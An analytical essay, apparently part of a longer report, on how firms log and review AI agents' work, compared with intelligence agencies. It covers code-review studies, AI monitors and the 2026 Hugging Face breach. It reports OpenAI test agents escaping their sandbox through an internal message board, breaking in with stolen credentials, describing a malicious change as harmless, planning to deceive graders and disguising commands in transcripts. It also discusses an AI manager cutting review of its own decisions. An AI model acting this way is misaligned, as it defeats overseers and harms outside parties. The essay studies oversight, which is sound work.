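Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applicants, and in March the system starts wrongly rejecting people with foreign degrees. One of them complains in August. An employer with no logs has broken the law and can't explain what happened. An employer that kept logs but read none can trace the fault, but the applicant's lawyer can point out that it had the evidence for five months. An employer that read a sample in April and stopped using the system is in the best position, and one that saw the problem then and kept using the system is in the worst.

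Reading the logs therefore helps a firm if it will act on what it finds, but hurts it otherwise. A manager who isn't sure her superiors would let her switch off a profitable system may keep complete logs in case she needs them but prefer not to read them. This is the closest parallel to the intelligence agencies, whose heads had little reason to order a test that might show their sensors collected too much.

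The evidence for this incentive is mostly the wording of the law. Agent Liability EU, a website about liability for AI agents, calls the log the primary evidence in any investigation after an incident, whether by a regulator, a court or an insurer. That sounds right, but it's one website's opinion, and Article 26's duties don't yet apply, so no court has decided what "reason to consider" means for a firm with unread logs. If judges decide that a firm should have known whatever its logs contained, the firm will no longer benefit from not knowing.

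After a failure, an intelligence agency can say that it lacked the data and ask for another satellite. A firm that logged everything can't use that excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behavior. Anthropic could still have blamed its monitoring tools, which would have been the closest equivalent to asking for a satellite, because better tools can be bought.

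### Who sells logging

Storing logs at 60 cents a month brings in far less money than selling the software that captures, organizes and certifies them. Sellers of this software already cite the AI Act to promote it. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* offers to log "every inference step", meaning each computation a model makes in producing an output, in records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Article 12 covers only relevant events, so the product records much more than the law requires.

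Flux Point Studios, another vendor, warns that a system may outlive a firm's contract with the software company that keeps its logs. The warning is fair, though the vendor has a commercial interest in making it.

Two vendors' web pages are evidence of marketing but don't show the size of the market. The pressure from vendors looks weak compared with that from the satellite industry. Nobody has to commit to a logging system years before it works, and canceling one doesn't destroy a skilled workforce that the government might need later. A firm that regrets its choice can change it within months. Many vendors also sell AI systems that read logs, so they gain from reading as well as storage.

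Outsourcing companies could sell human review, and they would have good reason to argue for more of it. But review is harder to sell than logging, because a customer can more easily see that an archive of logs is complete than that someone has read it carefully.

### Review slows the work

One objection to review is its cost, and another is the time it takes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

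Suppose a task takes ten hours of work and one hour of review. If agents do the work a hundred times faster, it takes six minutes, and review takes up 91 percent of the total 66 minutes. Doubling the agents' speed would then save only three minutes, while cutting the review to six minutes would save 54. Anyone rewarded for finished tasks will soon want to shorten the review, even if they are careful.

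The habit can develop without leaders deciding on it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of Anthropic's findings, shows that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, are more likely than new users to let it act without asking. In the longest sessions, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be moving from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That could be better oversight than approving everything while tired, but only if they watch what the agent does.

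Teams inside a firm may also treat reviewers' time as free, the way officials treat satellite images. In the cost example, reviewing a 0.1 percent sample costs about 17 cents for every hour an agent runs. If a central office pays for review, a team that launches a thousand more agents bears none of that cost, and the same reviewers have to cover more work. Charging each team 17 cents per agent-hour would fix this. The Aspin-Brown commission rejected charging for intelligence partly because warnings matter most to people who didn't ask for them. That objection doesn't apply here, because each team would pay for checks on its own agents whether it wanted them or not.

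Budget cuts would hurt reviewers too. Deleting all its logs would save a firm less than a tenth of 1 percent of what it spends on having people review a sample of them, so any real saving has to come from cutting reviewers or agents. Agents that earn money would be protected, much as contracts protected intelligence agencies' satellites when budgets fell.

### If an AI system sets the budget

Whether an AI manager would cut review is still hypothetical, at least at Anthropic. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, and Raj reports that it wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured. But a firm that lets agents assign work to other agents could reasonably let one of them divide the budget too.

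An AI manager would face the same tradeoff as a human one. If its instructions are to finish as many tasks as possible, review slows it down, and it has no career or reputation to lose when an unreviewed mistake comes out. If its instructions include a minimum amount of review, it might meet that minimum more reliably than a hurried person would. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on what its instructions require and its training rewards. Few firms can currently specify how much review they want, because they haven't measured what review achieves.

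The more serious problem is that the reviewers would be checking the manager's own decisions. An AI manager that controls their budget can reduce scrutiny of its work without hiding anything, by concluding that the money would do more good elsewhere. People can do this too, as when an agency like the NRO proposes a smaller budget for its own inspector general. The obvious safeguard is to have people outside the manager's control set the review budget, but that works only as long as they resist the same pressure for speed.

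### What a firm can do that an agency can't

Unlike an intelligence agency, which can't redesign a foreign navy to make it easier to watch, a firm can redesign its agents. It can take away their access to systems they don't need, or have them prepare drafts that take effect only after a check. Suppose the firm in the example changes its tools so that nine-tenths of the irreversible actions become reversible. It could then check all of the remaining 4,800 irreversible actions an hour with 80 reviewers. Before the change, it would have needed 800. The redesign may make the firm safer than any amount of reading would, so a low reading rate could be the result of a good decision.

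A firm can also stop an AI agent within seconds, so it often needs to know only that something looks wrong, whereas a spy agency needs to understand its target well enough to advise a president.

AI systems can also read the logs. Models read text in tokens, which are about four characters each. If we further assume that reading a million tokens costs $1, an AI monitor could read each hour's 6 million actions for $7,500, compared with $5 million for human reviewers.

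The monitor is most useful for choosing which actions people review. Suppose again that one action in 100,000 is harmful, and that the monitor catches 90 percent of those but also flags one harmless action in a thousand. Each hour it flags about 6,050 actions, 54 of them harmful. A hundred reviewers can check nearly all of these and find 900 times as many harmful actions as they would in a random sample of about the same size. They will also see more than a hundred false alarms for every harmful action, which is tedious and can make reviewers careless. The monitor misses six harmful actions an hour, and people can find these only if they also review a sample of the actions it didn't flag.

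Firms reduce false alarms by using monitors in layers. At OpenAI, probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models then examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can go through the full record before the system alerts a person. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed an earlier attack by its agents through the new system, which raised the alarm about 30 minutes after they escaped their test environment. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what it had to catch, so this was an easier test than an attack nobody has seen before.

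Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, or records of model sessions, that picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, which no staff of human readers could have done, and found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. But an earlier, smaller search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts it should have covered, including one of the four incidents. An AI monitor can't judge records it isn't given, and a person has to notice when they are missing.

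If AI readers keep improving, the firm may need fewer people to read logs, and the share of logs that a person sees would fall further. That could be a sign of progress, as with software that interprets satellite images. It could also mean that two copies of the same model, one working and one monitoring, miss the same problems. The planted cases described above would help show which is happening, as long as people design them.

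### Reasons to keep less

A firm has to worry that an opponent in court will read what it stores, while an intelligence agency usually doesn't. In a lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other, and agents' logs may contain customers' messages, employees' complaints and a model's reasoning about both. European data protection law also restricts how long a firm may keep personal data, and the AI Act's logging duties don't override that law.

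These pressures discourage logging everything. A cautious legal department could treat the act's six-month minimum as a maximum and delete each log as soon as the law allows. That would save almost no money on storage and could lose a lot of useful information. One of the four incidents that Anthropic found dates from January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. If it had deleted its logs after six months, the record would already have been gone.

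## What firms running AI agents record and what people read

Software development is a good place to measure how much of an AI system's work people read. Programmers keep their code in systems that automatically store every change, along with the reviewers' names and comments. Recording everything costs almost nothing, so only the amount of reading varies. The usual unit of measurement is the pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally checks before the team merges it into the shared code.

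### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but does not name the company.

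By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the researchers attribute six of the ten extra to AI. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46 percent at the company's April 2026 level of use.

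The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
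| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. As with overrides, the records can't show whether reviewers who approved without comment had read the changes carefully or not at all.

People still reviewed more pull requests than before. If the company had gone from 100 pull requests to 310, people would have reviewed about 211 instead of 89, and the number with a written comment would have risen from 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99.

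Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

Among merged pull requests that got written comments from a person, the slowest tenth once took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That cutoff peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across the whole company fell sooner because more and more changes skipped this kind of review.

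### Whether less reading did any harm

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Authors of AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature.

At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the share of pull requests reverted fell while the number of reverts rose. By that measure the average change improved, but customers may still have encountered more faults in total. Someone also has to notice a fault before the change is reverted, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, service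 failures and code that becomes hard to maintain.

The researchers are also cautious about the gain in output. Developers chose when to start using AI, and two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18 percent, with neither result statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The company's label for AI-written work may have gone mostly to safer changes. The study covered one firm with generous budgets and many new code repositories, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

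The amount of new code probably did more to overload reviewers than the company's target, which counted merged pull requests and ignored how well anyone had read them. The two-task model predicts that people will neglect reading under such a target, but output hardly changed when the company announced it. Output rose as each developer used AI more, and the pull requests got bigger, whereas developers trying to inflate the count would have made them smaller.

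The spending figures resemble those of an agency that buys satellites faster than it hires analysts. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for its main AI coding tool went from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code no person has read.

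### Review in public code

Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review in the open-source AI code of 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024, before AI agents were writing code. For pull requests with traceable AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very productive people probably account for most of it.

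The fall was much larger among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Human reviewers looked at fewer than 30 percent of their pull requests, down from about 50 percent in early 2024. Their work was getting less review than other people's even before agents arrived, so the drop of about 20 points is a fairer measure of what changed than the gap between them and everyone else. The paper found traces of AI use in only 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share is probably higher, so some of the code counted as AI-free may have had AI help.

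*On Autopilot* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI, probably because newcomers' work usually needs more checking. Speed alone doesn't show that the approvals were careless, because newcomers may have used AI for small, easy changes. The study does not establish what kinds of tasks these were or whether quality suffered.

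Researchers also disagree about how much work AI-written code makes for the people who review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of human review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, but AI-written changes there drew about 9 percent more human comments. Either way, the extra effort per change is small compared with the growth in the number of changes.

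### What OpenAI noticed before 20 July

A pull request is submitted for someone's approval, but most of what an agent does, such as running commands or fetching files, leaves only a log, and the work continues whether or not anyone reads it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of what a firm did with such records.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found that they could use an internal service that supplied software packages to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's incident report dates the first message on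 the service to 12 May, two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the service this way in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to the test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
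| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. Before that, on 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected.

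The three alerts came from unusual network traffic, a service that had stopped working and odd account activity. None came from a system that read what the agents were writing. OpenAI did have AI systems that read its models' written reasoning, but it had mostly used them to monitor its own staff's use of coding agents rather than research tests like this one. According to OpenAI, the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they planned to deceive the software that graded them.

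OpenAI attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, messages that drew in other agents, and previously unknown software flaws. It does not blame unread logs, but it accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

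The events of 27 June support Axios's account. People looked at the evidence that day and understood that the agents were using the service to communicate and to move around the network, but the decision about what to do was wrong. That mistake was partly excusable, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The analysts who discounted signs of an Indian nuclear test in 1998 had a similar problem, because they too interpreted the evidence according to what they strongly expected.

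Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, although an internal team had seen agents using it in May. Before September 2001, the CIA similarly failed to get its information about two of the hijackers to the people who needed it. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part when a model misbehaves and who may decide to stop its work.

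OpenAI could also have watched agents more closely when they worked on tasks that no model had ever solved, a safeguard that would have required hardly any reading. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI couldn't simply have deleted all 198 tasks, because it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

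### Reading 70,000 messages

After the attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to study the records. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, beginning on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, which OpenAI had copied on 20 July. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each a full record of one agent's reasoning and actions. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading at the speed assumed in the earlier cost example would need about 27 hours for one transcript and nearly 35,000 hours for all of them. Three people reading eight hours a day would need almost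 four years.

METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the people checked what they could. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

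The AI readers also tended to see events from the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as harmless. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reader to review the episode, it suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying. One of its reasons was that other agents on the message board had approved the change.

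The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. The team still judged that it couldn't have done the investigation in the time it had without AI.

The records were good but incomplete. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they ran a different command from the one they actually ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That may mean the logs recorded everything the agents submitted, which would be compatible with METR's finding that some entries were misleading. Intelligence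 agencies know this problem well because foreign governments hide things from satellites. Companies that sell logging, however, mostly promise only that nobody can alter a record after the system has made it.

Searching was much easier than reading, once someone knew what to search for. For METR's last visit, OpenAI found 1,196 relevant transcripts by searching for a short piece of text that marked messages on the board. Before the attack, a random sample might have worked nearly as well. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and about 1,200 joined the board. If there were 30,000 agents, a random sample of 100 transcripts, drawn once the board was busy, would have included about four that mentioned it, with less than a 2 percent chance of including none. With a quick AI summary of each transcript, a few people could have reviewed the sample in a day.

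METR's investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The limited scope matters more here, because the investigation didn't cover the earlier alerts or OpenAI's response to them. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

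### Who answers the alarms

Since the attack, OpenAI has extended the AI systems that monitor its models' reasoning to training and testing, and it aims to cover every use in which a model is connected to tools. The monitors check reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate with hindsight, as with the replay described earlier.

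The rule for what happens after a page may be the more important change. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule is affordable only if serious alerts are rare. If each takes the full 30 minutes, a post staffed around the clock can handle 48 a day and requires about four full-time employees. The monitor in the earlier cost example flagged about 6,050 actions an hour. If every flag counted as serious, the firm would need some 3,000 people on duty at once. OpenAI must therefore set a high threshold for paging anyone. That makes it easier to miss misbehavior that starts small, as it did in May, when the first message on the board was only a request for a missing file.

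OpenAI's plan doesn't give the share of activity that its monitors already cover, the number of alerts they raise or the number of people who answer them. Anthropic's published measures, including the 100 percent coverage mentioned earlier, don't show how many people receive the escalated cases or how long they spend on each. Coverage means only that an AI system processed the record. METR's experience suggests that this is much less useful than a careful person's reading, but far more useful than leaving the record unread.

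OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when the people it pages don't respond within a short time. That would help if everyone were asleep or busy, but not if they saw the evidence and misjudged it.
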